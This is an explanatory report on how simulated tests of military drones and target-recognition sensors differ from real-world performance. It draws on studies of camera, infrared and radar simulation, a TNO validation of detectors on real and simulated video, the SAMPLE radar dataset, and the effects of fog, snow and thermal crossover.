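# The Sim-to-Real Gap in Testing Military Autonomous and Perception Systems

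## What the sim-to-real gap is and why military testing depends on simulation

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a system does in simulation and what it does in the corresponding real situation. Armed forces make heavy use of simulators to test two overlapping technologies, autonomy and perception systems. Autonomy is software that chooses a vehicle's or weapon's actions without a human commanding each one. A perception system is the sensors and software that detect, classify and track objects. If a drone finds 95% of the trucks in a simulated valley and 70% in the real one, the gap is 25 percentage points, and a commander who relies on the simulated figure will overestimate how many trucks the drone can find.

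A simulator can be easier than reality and miss failures that would happen in the field, or it can produce failures that would not happen there. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, missed failures create false confidence, while false alarms waste engineers' effort.

### Why forces test in simulation

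The most obvious reason to test in simulation is the number of possible conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the factors that can change how an autonomous system behaves: sun angle, cloud, wind, vegetation, snow, surface hardness, bystanders, wildlife, radio traffic, the enemy's actions, and the number of friendly units nearby. These could easily produce billions to trillions of combinations. Flying the same sortie a hundred times helps little because it shows only how much results vary under one combination.

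Self-driving cars show how much real-world testing a safety claim can require. *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (Coley, Fulker and McConachie, 2019) cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that a car would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to demonstrate the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence and a precision of 20%. Estimating a rate that precisely takes about 96 events, (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that drove about 275 million miles without a death could rule out a rate worse than the human one. By February 2019 the car developer Waymo claimed over 10 million miles on roads and over 7 billion in simulation. Mileage is also a crude measure, as Coley and colleagues point out, because driving on clear motorways, however far, reveals little about driving in a crowded city.

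Live trials also cost more in defence, where munitions are far more expensive than the fuel a test car burns. The National Academies' *Digital Infrastructure Needs for Operational Testing* (2021), written to advise the US government, gives the example of hypersonic weapons, which need a very large test area and use up an expensive vehicle in each test. Some trials are too dangerous to run live, such as testing whether an uncrewed ship can cope with another ship that ignores the collision rules. Coley and colleagues describe how the defence company Thales examines collision-rule behaviour in many simulated encounters, supported by sea trials.

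Secrecy and the limits of test ranges also lead militaries to rely on simulation. Forces can't realistically hide an open-air test from foreign observers. They also can't give radar-identification software a steady supply of signals from radars the enemy hasn't fielded yet, but a simulation built on intelligence can generate plausible ones. The F-35 fighter shows how heavily testing can depend on simulation. In 2021 the aircraft was well into production, but delays to its Joint Simulation Environment had held up both its operational testing and the decision on full-rate production.

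Missy Cummings, then an engineering professor at Duke University, told a National Academies workshop that simulation might do for "baby testing" but "simply cannot represent the uncertainty of the real world". The National Academies committee took the milder view that models will always need real data to ground them, and that more simulation is unlikely to reduce the load on test ranges. Cummings's warning is a good argument against relying on simulation alone, but some live trials are impossible, so testers still have to find out how wrong a given simulator is, about which system, and in which conditions.

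Simulation supports both developmental and operational testing in the US military. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which covers the Department of the Air Force, defines these two stages. Developmental testing runs during design, to find faults and check specifications. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under conditions as close as possible to combat, to find out whether they can accomplish the mission with it. For the operational stage, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) treats simulation as a complement to live data, particularly for infrequent and dangerous conditions. Its companion, *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), covers how testers must validate the simulator.

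### One simulated test, step by step

A small drone with an infrared camera might, for example, have to find a truck and follow it. A simulated test of this drone is a loop that repeats many times a second.

The simulator starts with a scene that specifies the terrain, the weather, and the position, speed and attitude of every object, including the drone and the truck. Errors can enter at this stage because developers simplify terrain and objects to save computing time, and they script the people. For example, the simulated truck driver keeps to a route, but a real driver may hear the drone and pull in under some trees.

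A sensor model then converts the scene into the image the camera would produce. It must also reproduce noise, calibration errors and delay, and a mistake in any of these changes the data the rest of the drone receives.

Next, the perception software processes the image and identifies a truck and its position. Testers can often run the drone's real software at this step, but its output may still be wrong because the simulated image was wrong. Some simulators skip the camera and the perception software and supply perfect state information, meaning the true positions, speeds and attitudes. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that testing with such ideal inputs leads testers to overestimate what a system can do.

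The policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that turns observations into actions, in this case a turn or a climb. This can be the real software too, but testers like to run simulations faster than real time, and decision software built for real time may not behave realistically at that speed. Engineers may also have to compress a network to fit the drone's processor, and the network that flies then differs slightly from the one in the laboratory.

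A vehicle model computes how the drone moves in response. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists the battery as a source of error. Motor torque depends on voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age, and simulators rarely model any of this. As a result, a drone that completes a hard climb in simulation can fail to complete it in real flight.

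The drone's new position produces a new scene, and the loop starts again. This feedback distinguishes a closed-loop test from replaying recorded video through a detector. Missing a truck in a replay affects only the result for that frame, but in a closed-loop test the drone may turn the wrong way after the miss, and the next image may contain no truck.

In the notation of Aljalbout and colleagues, the world has a state *s*, the sensors produce an observation according to a model *O*, the policy π picks an action *a*, and a transition rule *T* gives the next state. A simulator replaces the real *O* and *T* with approximations. The Department of Defense guidebook describes the same cycle in older military terms: observe, orient, decide, act. Orienting and deciding happen entirely in software, so a simulator can often run the real code for those steps, but it has to imitate observing and acting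 because they involve the physical world.

Testers can replace some simulated parts of a test with real ones. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, for example, the actual flight computer runs on simulated inputs. Tests are therefore more often partly simulated than fully simulated, so Lambertenghi and colleagues record what is real separately for the scenario, the other actors, perception, localization, actuation and the control computer.

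### What counts as the gap

A simulator can be inaccurate without producing a gap. Fidelity is how closely it reproduces some stated aspect of reality, and a simulator with the wrong colour of sky has low fidelity in that respect, but a drone that navigates by radar will fly the same under it. Aljalbout and colleagues draw this line by distinguishing differences between the two environments from differences in performance. For the performance of a policy π they write

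G = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

where J is the reward the policy collects on average over a run, with later rewards counting for less.

The formula is convenient but omits information a tester needs. Because it uses an absolute value, it doesn't distinguish a simulator that makes the system look better than it is, which creates false confidence, from one that makes it look worse, which creates false alarms. Averages can also match by coincidence. Suppose the drone loses the truck in 10% of simulated runs, all at night, and in 10% of real flights, all at midday. If reward depends only on keeping the truck in view, G is close to zero even though the simulator is wrong about the conditions that cause every failure. Paired tests, which compare a real trial with a simulation run set to the same conditions, can reveal this mismatch.

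The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and real results that remains after enough runs of each to average out chance variation. Repeated runs of one simulated scenario can end differently, which software testers call flakiness, and so can repeated flights. If a simulator predicts 90% success, one failed flight is weak evidence of a gap. Even a drone with a true success rate of 90% has about a 7% chance of succeeding seven or fewer times in ten flights.

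A situation that nobody simulated is a separate problem from the sim-to-real gap. If the drone meets a truck under camouflage netting, and no simulated truck had netting, there is no simulated result to compare with the real one. The Department of Defense guidebook treats this as a problem of coverage, distinct from realism at any single test point. Testers address it by adding the scenario, whereas they address a gap by correcting the simulation model or allowing for its error. In 2023, a National Academies committee called it a certainty that deployed AI models will meet conditions absent from their training data.

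### How small errors compound

Suppose the drone's detector finds the truck in 95% of frames in simulation and 85% in the field, and the software needs five detections in a row to start a track. If frames are independent, this 10-point gap in detection becomes a 33-point gap in starting a track, because the chance of a track from any given five frames is 77% (0.95⁵) in simulation and 44% (0.85⁵) in the field.

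Independence is a doubtful assumption because consecutive frames show the same truck from nearly the same angle through the same air, so misses cluster. Suppose four in five encounters happen in clear air, where the detector still manages 95%, and the fifth happens in haze, where it manages 45%. The average is still 85%, but the chance of a track is 77% in clear air, 2% in haze and 62% overall. Assuming independence therefore exaggerated the overall loss and hid the fact that it occurs in haze. It also overstated the benefit of waiting. With independent frames at 85%, three separate tries of five frames would raise the chance of a track from 44% to 83%, but in haze they raise it only from 2% to about 5%.

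The effect of a weak detector depends just as much on the rule the drone applies to its detections. If any three detections out of five were enough, the drone would meet the rule 99.9% of the time in simulation and 97% in the field, assuming independent detections, and the same weak detector would hardly matter. Testers therefore can't predict how well the whole drone will perform from the detector's score alone. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, makes the general point that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate directly with operational performance.

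### Training a policy and predicting its performance

Engineers use simulators to train policies and to predict how finished systems will perform, and a simulator can be good enough for one purpose but not the other.

A simulator used for training needs to produce a policy that works in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues note that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary for this, since a robust policy can tolerate the differences. Training in simulation played a key role in developing the racing drones that beat human champions. One common technique is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's parameters at random so that the policy does not depend on one setting. If engineers trained a drone in random winds far worse than any it would meet, it might succeed in 60% of simulated flights and 95% of real ones. The simulator would have worked well for training,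 but anyone who used the 60% to predict real performance would wrongly reject the drone.

Conversely, a simulator that accurately predicts how a hand-written autopilot will fly may be unsuitable for training a policy. The autopilot may keep to manoeuvres for which engineers have checked the model, but training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, which can include behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong.

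The US DoD Manual 5000.101 bars the use of training data to evaluate operational performance and requires an independent test set that developers never receive. Either set may contain synthetic data. Keeping the sets separate guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it is much less effective against a fault in the simulator. If one simulator generates both sets and renders engines too hot, a detector can learn to rely on the excess heat and pass the test because the test data contains the same error. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, until test procedures for it mature.

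### What military systems add to the civil problem

Carmakers face the same gap in an easier setting, because drivers and pedestrians can be erratic but rarely try to defeat the car. A military simulator has to represent an opponent's tactics in detail, along with deliberate interference with sensors and communications. A military system also has more ways to go wrong. Coley and colleagues reduce a car's options to accelerating, braking and steering, while a military system may also switch on a fire-control radar or release a weapon.

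Data on the targets are scarce. Machine learning needs large, representative samples, and the Department of Defense guidebook notes that these are hard to get for combat against a foreign adversary. A car company can collect more data each day from vehicles already on the road and retrain on the cases its software handled badly. But forward military units often lack the bandwidth to send recordings home.

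Missions can also change after a system is built. The guidebook gives the examples of a surveillance aircraft that relies on GPS, built for a low-intensity conflict and then needed in a war where GPS is unavailable, and a ground vehicle built for well-marked American roads and then sent somewhere with no markings. If a simulation matched trials in the original setting, that is only weak evidence that it will match reality in the new one. Simulation models from the car industry help only partly, because military platforms carry sensors, such as sonar, that carmakers have had no reason to model.

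## How simulated cameras, infrared sensors and radar differ from real ones

When a drone's software detects a truck in simulation but misses it in the field, the cause is often the sensor model, which produces the simulated image. Cameras, infrared sensors and radars work on different physical principles, and their models fail in different ways.

### Visible light

To simulate a photograph, a renderer first calculates how light travels from the sun and sky to the surfaces in the scene and on to the camera, using a 3D model of each object and a description of how each material reflects light. Game engines such as Unity simplify this calculation so they can draw many frames a second. DIRSIG, a tool from the Rochester Institute of Technology, is slower because it computes the physical brightness at each wavelength, which also lets it simulate infrared images.

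A renderer's output is cleaner than a real photograph. In a real camera, the lens spreads each point of light over several pixels, and the sensor counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, so the relative noise is about 1/√N. A daylight pixel that collects 10,000 photons fluctuates by about 1%, and a night pixel that collects 100 fluctuates by about 10%. The electronics then add more noise. Exposure control can keep the shutter open longer to gather more light, but a truck moving at 20 metres a second travels 20 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, which blurs it in the image. Compression for the radio link then discards fine detail.

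Simulators often leave out noise, blur and compression, or add them afterwards as filters. Without noise and compression, a distant truck keeps contrast that a real camera would lose, and the detector scores too high. Too much blur makes it score too low. The effects also depend on each other. When a camera lengthens its exposure at dusk, noise falls and motion blur increases. A simulator with separate settings for noise and blur can produce combinations that no real camera would.

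Errors in the 3D models matter too. *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors trained only on simulated images to tell 15 military vehicles apart. On real images, accuracy reached 85% for some vehicles and zero for others, and it rose with the number of polygons in the vehicle's 3D model. The T-90 tank model had 12,261 polygons and the M109 howitzer model had 625, and the detector labelled far too many vehicles as T-90s. When the team cut the models to about 1,000 polygons each, the predictions became more balanced, but overall accuracy fell. The coarse models evidently lacked detail that the detector needed, though the team suspects that texture and accurate shape may matter more than polygon count.

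Some researchers now generate images without modelling the scene. Hofmeijer, Schutte and Heslinga (2026) adapted a text-to-image model to military vehicles using 8 or 24 real photographs per class, then trained a detector on the generated images. This may suit training, but testing how detection changes with range or exposure requires a simulator that lets the tester set them.

### TNO's comparison of simulated and real test images

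Most research on simulated images concerns their use in training. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, examined whether simulated images can replace real ones in testing. The Dutch defence ministry partly funded the study. The researchers used road traffic scenes because real and simulated versions of the same scenes were available.

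They ran a large and a small version of YOLOv8, an off-the-shelf detector. Both had learned from ordinary real photographs, with no special training for bad weather. The team scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds vehicles, labels them correctly and draws boxes in the right place. A box counted if its overlap with the true box was at least 25% of the area the two covered together. The team chose this lenient threshold because finding the vehicle mattered more than outlining it.

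Five of the scenes came from KITTI, a set of videos filmed from a car in Karlsruhe, which other researchers had recreated frame by frame as Virtual KITTI 2. TNO built the other four itself. The team reconstructed an intersection in Eindhoven from aerial images and public building data, scattered vehicles along the lanes at random, and matched the light and weather to four real videos. Each of these conditions had 60 labelled real frames and 1,000 simulated ones. The large detector scored as follows, with the discrepancy equal to the real score minus the simulated one:

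| Scene | Real | Simulated | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe, crowded urban area | 0.75 | 0.63 | +0.12 |
| Karlsruhe, urban road and busy intersection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Karlsruhe, intersection, camera mostly still | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 |
| Karlsruhe, forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Karlsruhe, highway | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Eindhoven, day | 0.79 | 0.73 | +0.06 |
| Eindhoven, day with rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | +0.07 |
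| Eindhoven, night | 0.76 | 0.56 | +0.20 |
| Eindhoven, night with rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | +0.02 |

In Karlsruhe, the detector's easiest and hardest scenes were the same in simulation as in reality. Where the simulated results were far off, they mostly understated the detector's performance.

Part of the Karlsruhe discrepancy probably comes from differences in how the real and simulated frames were labelled. People labelled the real frames and skipped many partly hidden cars, so detecting one of these counted as a false positive. The simulator labelled vehicles automatically, including some that a person can barely make out, so overlooking one of these counted as a miss. In the crowded urban scene, the large detector had 3,028 false positives and 345 misses on real frames, compared with 913 false positives and 1,681 misses on simulated ones. In the forest scene, some of the real cars were also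 missing from the virtual version. Testers should rule out such errors before attributing the discrepancy to the sensor model.

The Eindhoven scores at night are more worrying. On real video, darkness alone lowered the large detector's score by 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.15. In simulation, darkness lowered the score by 0.17, and adding rain raised it by 0.03. The two scores for a rainy night nearly agree, at 0.61 and 0.59, so anyone who had checked only that condition would have approved the simulator and then wrongly concluded from it that darkness was the problem and rain was harmless. The real figures are also uncertain, because each comes from 60 frames of one video.

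Fokkinga and colleagues also applied statistical tests, and the results depended on which test they used. An ordinary t-test on the urban road and intersection scene found no significant difference between the large detector's real and simulated averages, both 0.50. A paired t-test, which compares the scores frame by frame and can therefore detect smaller differences, did find one (p = 0.014). On the forest road, the paired test gave p < 0.001 for a difference of 0.02, which is too small to matter to most commanders. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of frame scores instead of the average, found no significant difference in either scene. All three tests treat frames as independent, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the Karlsruhe p-values overstate the evidence.

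The team also looked for a check that needs no labelled real images. They compared how the detector's confidence varied with a vehicle's distance in real and simulated frames. For the large detector, the curves matched statistically in only one of the five Karlsruhe scenes and in none of the Eindhoven conditions. Many of the curves also fitted the data poorly. The team concluded that nobody has yet found a way to validate simulated test images without real ones.

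### Infrared

A thermal camera records radiation that surfaces emit because they are warm, along with radiation that they reflect from their surroundings. Leaving aside what the air absorbs and adds, the radiance from an opaque surface is

L = ε B(T) + (1 − ε) L_env

where B(T) is the radiance of a perfect emitter at temperature T, ε is the emissivity (the fraction of B that the real surface emits) and L_env is the radiation arriving from the surroundings. At a wavelength of 10 micrometres and a temperature of 27 °C, B rises by about 1.6% per degree. Suppose a modeller gives a truck's paint an emissivity of 0.95 when the true value is 0.90. Under a clear sky so cold that it contributes almost nothing, the simulated roof looks over 3 °C too warm. Under low, warm cloud the error nearly vanishes, because reflected radiation makes up for the missing emission. A validation trial on an overcast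 day would therefore miss it.

Temperature is harder to get right than emissivity because it depends on the past. For a thin plate, a simple heat balance is

C dT/dt = αS + Q − h(T − T_air)

where C is the plate's heat capacity per square metre, α is the share of sunlight S that it absorbs, Q is heat from the engine, and h lumps together the losses to the air and surroundings. Once the sun has set and the engine is off, the plate's excess heat decays with a time constant of C/h. With h at 15 watts per square metre per degree, that is about 4 minutes for a steel panel 1 millimetre thick and 84 minutes for armour 20 millimetres thick. An hour later the panel has cooled to the temperature of the air, while the armour still holds about half its excess heat.

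A simulator that gives the whole vehicle one temperature, or computes temperatures only from the current weather, gets this pattern wrong. MuSES, a thermal modelling program from ThermoAnalytics, solves the heat balance over a 3D model of the vehicle, but the user has to supply the vehicle's history, such as how long the engine ran and when it last stood in shade. If every simulated truck has a hot engine, the test doesn't cover trucks that have been parked since the previous evening.

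Infrared sensors add errors that a simple noise model doesn't capture. Each pixel has its own gain and offset, which drift as the camera warms up. The camera periodically corrects them by viewing a uniform surface, usually a shutter, but faint stripes and spots remain in the same place from frame to frame. Averaging 16 frames cuts random noise to a quarter but doesn't reduce this fixed pattern. If a simulator adds new random noise to each frame but no fixed pattern, a tracker that averages frames will detect faint targets better in simulation than it would with a real camera.

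Published infrared results mostly concern training, and they are fairly encouraging. *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, a review by Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues, cites a 2020 study by Westlake and colleagues in which a ship detector trained only on synthetic infrared images reached high precision and recall on real ones. It also cites work by Spell and colleagues (2024), in which real and simulated infrared images together trained a better detector than real images alone. Neither result shows that a detector's score on synthetic infrared images predicts its score on real ones.

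### Radar

The basic radar equation gives the power of an echo:

P_r = P_t G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

Here P_t is the transmitted power, G the antenna gain, λ the wavelength, R the range and σ the radar cross-section, which measures how strongly the target reflects the signal back towards the radar. Doubling the range cuts the echo's power to a sixteenth. At the same range, nearly all the difference between a tank's echo and a truck's comes from σ, which can change sharply when the vehicle turns by a few degrees.

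Recognising a vehicle by radar usually takes more than the strength of one echo. Synthetic aperture radar produces an image by combining echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path, which gives a small antenna the resolution of a much longer one. To simulate such an image, a program computes how pulses bounce off a 3D model of the target. Solving the wave equations exactly takes too long for an object the size of a tank, so programs such as Xpatch, which the US Air Force uses, trace rays from surface to surface. This approximation works best for surfaces much larger than the wavelength.

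Small errors in a simulated target's shape matter because radar echoes add and cancel, so a hatch left ajar can change the image. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, moving a surface 0.75 centimetres towards the radar shortens the round trip by half a wavelength, so two echoes that reinforced each other now cancel.

The ground produces its own echoes, called clutter. It also creates multipath, in which part of the pulse bounces off the ground on its way to or from the target, arrives late and shows up in the wrong place. When the echoes are processed into an image, an error in the aircraft's recorded path blurs it, and a very bright reflector spills energy into neighbouring pixels. If a simulator leaves out these effects, a classifier can come to depend on crisp bright points that real images don't have.

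### SAMPLE and the synthetic-to-measured experiments

In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a set of measured radar images of ten vehicle types, each paired with a synthetic image made to match it. The measured images came from MSTAR, an airborne radar collection then over 20 years old. The set has 806 pairs for training, with the radar pointed 14 to 16 degrees below horizontal, and 539 for testing, at 17 degrees.

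*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how its makers tried to remove every difference they could control between the simulated and real radar images. They used photographs from the original flights to set the doors, hatches and equipment on each 3D model, and copied the radar's settings and image processing. Some differences remained. The simulated ground was flat, evenly rough and empty, while the real ground had slopes, rocks, plants and varying soil. The simulated vehicles had no dents or dirt, and the ray-based calculation was approximate.

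To the eye, vehicles in the synthetic images match those in the measured images in position, orientation and brightness. A neural network trained on measured images and tested on others taken from a similar angle was almost always right, but one trained only on synthetic images was much less accurate on measured ones. The team also plotted the features that a network trained on measured images extracted from both sets. Synthetic images of each vehicle mostly landed next to the measured ones without mixing with them, and they formed looser clusters. This suggests that a classifier trained on real data would also score lower on these synthetic images than on real ones, which is the comparison a tester cares about.

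Researchers have often used synthetic radar images to enlarge a measured training set. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) studied the harder case of training only on synthetic images and testing on measured ones. They pointed out that enlarging a set requires some measured data to begin with. A force facing a new enemy vehicle may have no radar images of it.

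Some remedies change the images. Scarnati and Lewis (2019), in *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment*, smoothed out speckle (the grainy pattern that interfering echoes leave), reduced the number of brightness levels and used clutter transfer for the backgrounds. These changes helped when the network was trained without measured images, so part of the lost accuracy probably came from the speckle and backgrounds rather than the vehicles. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) also attributes visible differences in speckle and ground brightness to the uniform simulated surface in the SAMPLE dataset.

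Adding a few real images to synthetic training data has given mixed results. For radar, Parks, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Graph pretraining approach to utilize synthetic data for SAR ATR*, tried two natural ways of transferring knowledge from synthetic images with limited measured data, and neither worked. Heslinga and colleagues had more success with photographs. Their detector for 15 military vehicles, trained on simulated photographs, scored an average precision of 0.34 on real ones, and adding two real photographs per vehicle to the training data raised this to 0.56. Their network had already been trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, which may explain the difference, since radar has no public collection of comparable size.

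Synthetic training caused trouble even on SAMPLE, and good results there would still overstate what to expect in the field. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that SAMPLE's makers shifted the measured images to line up with their synthetic counterparts. An operator can't do that, because choosing the matching synthetic image requires knowing what the vehicle is. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) and *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) add that a real vehicle may differ a lot from the 3D model used in training, and that SAMPLE has no variants of any vehicle. A classifier in service will also meet vehicles outside SAMPLE's ten classes. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, added other MSTAR images to the set so that researchers could test how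 classifiers handle such vehicles.

### Judging fidelity by the detector's errors

People recognise a vehicle by its outline and parts and pay little attention to image grain. A neural network can use any regularity that helped it in training, including noise, texture and background. Heslinga and colleagues note that such shortcuts typically fail on data from another source. A simulated image can therefore look realistic to a person but lack something the detector relies on, or contain something that misleads it.

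Visual realism has been a poor guide to whether perception systems behave the same way on simulated and real images. *Synscapes* (2018) rated the complexity and realism of the first Virtual KITTI as low, yet its makers had found that object trackers behaved similarly on its scenes and on the real ones. TNO's simulated night scenes looked realistic to the people who made them, but the large detector's score on them was off by 0.20.

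Numerical comparisons of images don't measure how many vehicles a detector misses either. The structural similarity index compares local brightness, contrast and structure in two images, and the Fréchet inception distance compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. A clear separation between real and simulated features can be harmless. When Heslinga and colleagues added 24 real photographs per vehicle to their simulated training set, the detector scored 0.76 on real images, although its features for real and simulated images still fell into clearly distinct groups. In SAMPLE, however, a similar separation accompanied a large loss of accuracy.

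A more direct check is to run the detector on matched real and simulated images and compare its mistakes by condition, range and type of vehicle. At the Eindhoven intersection, the detector regularly labelled vehicles in the top corners of the image as aeroplanes in both real and simulated frames. On dry nights, however, it missed 37% of the simulated vehicles and only 22% of the real ones, and the simulated vehicles it missed were often distant cars. This breakdown gives engineers reason to examine headlights, street lighting and sensor noise at long range, which they could not have learned from an average score.

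However, agreement between errors on real and simulated images applies only to the detector that was tested. On the Karlsruhe intersection filmed with a mostly still camera, the large detector's average scores on real and simulated frames did not differ significantly on the ordinary t-test, but the small detector scored significantly higher on simulated frames (0.64) than on real ones (0.57). Military developers retrain their detectors often, and each new version may depend on different details of the image. Testers therefore also need checks on the image itself, such as measured noise, blur, surface temperature or clutter strength, which remain valid when the detector changes.

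Fokkinga and colleagues suggest a more modest use for simulated images: finding the conditions that give a detector trouble, then collecting real data in those conditions. For this, the simulator only has to rank conditions correctly by difficulty. But in their own night scenes, the simulation ranked a dry night as the hardest condition for the large detector, when a wet night was hardest in reality.

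## Weather, smoke, dust and light

A simulator that models the camera well can still misrepresent the effects of fog, rain, smoke and dust, because these change the light before it reaches the lens. In TNO's night scenes, real rain made vehicles much harder to detect, while simulated rain made them slightly easier to detect.

### How haze removes contrast

Particles in hazy air scatter or absorb some of the light travelling from a truck to a camera. They also scatter sunlight into the camera, which brightens the truck and its background alike. For a horizontal view through uniform haze, the contrast left after a distance R is

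C(R) = C₀ exp(−βR)

where C₀ is the contrast close up and β, the extinction coefficient, measures how strongly the air removes light. Meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.02 gives V ≈ 3.9/β.

Suppose the truck is 3 km away. If β is 0.2 per km, visibility is about 20 km and 55% of the contrast remains. If β is 1 per km, visibility is 3.9 km and only 5% remains.

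A drone looking down may do worse than this, because the haze can be much brighter than the ground. If k is the brightness of thick haze divided by the brightness of the ground, then

C(R) = C₀ / (1 + k(exp(βR) − 1))

With k = 1 this reduces to the first formula. Over dark forest in sunshine, k might be 5. A β of 0.2 per km then leaves 20% of the contrast at 3 km, compared with 55% when k = 1. A simulator that adds haze of the right brightness to each pixel reproduces this loss, but one that only scales contrast by exp(−βR) makes the truck too easy to find.

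### What a uniform fog filter leaves out

A common way to simulate fog is to blend each pixel of a clear image with a fog colour. The clear pixel gets the weight exp(−βd), where d is the distance to the object in that pixel, and the fog colour gets the rest. *Real-World Adverse Weather Image Restoration via Dual-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines this kind of filter with a semi-transparent layer of rain or snow. Its printed formula swaps the two weights, which would hide near objects and leave distant ones clear. This is probably a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the correct behaviour, but the same mistake is easy to make in a simulator.

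Real fog is patchy, so a filter that applies one average density can mispredict how often a detector succeeds. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove 10,000 km through northern Europe, mostly in winter conditions, and found that extreme weather occurs only locally and changes very quickly (*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, 2019). Suppose a drone's detector needs 10% of the contrast to find a truck at 3 km, and the extinction coefficient β is 0.2 per km on half the drone's attempts and 1.8 on the other half. The drone finds the truck half the time, but a uniform filter set to the average β of 1 leaves 5% of the contrast, so it predicts that the drone will never find it. If the values are 0.2 and 1.2, the average of 0.7 leaves 12%, and the filter predicts success every time, although the drone still finds the truck only half the time.

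Fog causes a further problem for lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. The pulse crosses the fog twice, so the echo weakens by a factor of exp(−2βR), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient and R is the distance to the object, on top of the usual loss with distance. When visibility is 50 metres, an object 25 metres away returns only 2% of the light it would return in clear air. Droplets near the sensor also produce echoes that can be mistaken for objects. In a fog chamber, Bijelic and colleagues found that lidar reached no further than about 25 metres once visibility fell below 50 metres. A simulator that only deletes distant lidar points reproduces the lost range but not the false echoes. *WILD SAM* (2026) lists more detailed lidar simulators, including one that calculates which particles block each laser beam in snowfall and another for cold weather that adds exhaust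 gas.

A falling raindrop crosses the image in a frame or two, but a drop on the lens blurs the same patch until it runs off or someone wipes it away. If a simulator draws new rain streaks in every frame but leaves the lens clean, a tracker that loses its target can recover it in the next frame. In the field, it may not be able to, because a drop on the lens can keep the target blurred.

Snow changes the target and the ground as well as the air. A dark truck stands out on fresh snow until snow covers the truck too. Snow also changes the infrared background, so Peck's *Thermal Variation in Vegetated or Snow-Covered Background Scenes* measured how much heat radiation snow and grass gave off through the day and across the seasons. Wet snow affects millimetre-wave radar very differently from dry snow because water and ice have different effects on the waves. *An Empirical Model for Near Millimeter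 Wave Snow Extinction and Backscatter* (1982) uses air temperature to distinguish wet snow from dry.

Many simulators offer a simple intensity setting for weather, which can represent few of these effects. *SimD3* (2026), a synthetic dataset for detecting drones, used such settings to render the same scenes in conditions from light haze or snowfall to dense fog and heavy snow. CARLA, a driving simulator, cannot render snow, according to *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025). Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-recognition programme, reportedly lost much of its accuracy in snow.

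### Thermal crossover

A thermal camera can lose a target in clear air during thermal crossover, when the target and the ground behind it send the same amount of infrared radiation to the camera, usually because they have reached about the same temperature. Crossover normally happens twice a day. For example, thin metal becomes colder than a road overnight, warmer than the road after sunrise, and colder again in the evening.

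Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2016), in *Target Detection over the Diurnal Cycle Using a Multispectral Infrared Sensor*, filmed three plates for 24 hours from a university building in Beijing, about 100 metres away. They divided the camera's reading for each plate by its reading for the road, so a ratio of 1 means no contrast:

| Time | Galvanized sheet | Steel sheet | Wooden plate |
|---|---|---|---|
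| 03:00 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 06:50 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 12:30 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| 18:05 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| 21:00 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The two crossovers weakened the metal plates' contrast for up to four hours, while the wooden plate stayed distinguishable. A real truck combines thin panels with a heavy engine, so some parts may lose contrast while others stay visible.

A small temperature error in a simulator can shift the crossover considerably. If a panel warms by 2 degrees an hour relative to the road, a simulated panel that is 2 degrees too cold reaches the road's temperature an hour late. A paired test at 06:50 could then show a large discrepancy, even if the simulator correctly predicted how long the truck would be hard to find that morning. Testers can distinguish errors in timing from errors in duration by comparing results across the whole morning.

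Time of day also does not reliably predict how well a detector will perform. For *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods on air-based collection platforms* (2023), Gallagher and Oughton flew a drone over a road junction in Maryland at eight heights and five times of day. Their thermal detector had an average precision of 36%, compared with 59% for a colour detector and 60% for one that used blended images. The thermal detector did best after sunset (74%, from 16 metres) and worst after sunrise (2%, from 125 metres). Gallagher and Oughton had expected sunset to be harder because the ground is still warm from the day, and they warn that the result may depend on the season. Height also explains some of the difference, since distant objects lose detail in thermal images.

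### Smoke, dust and fire

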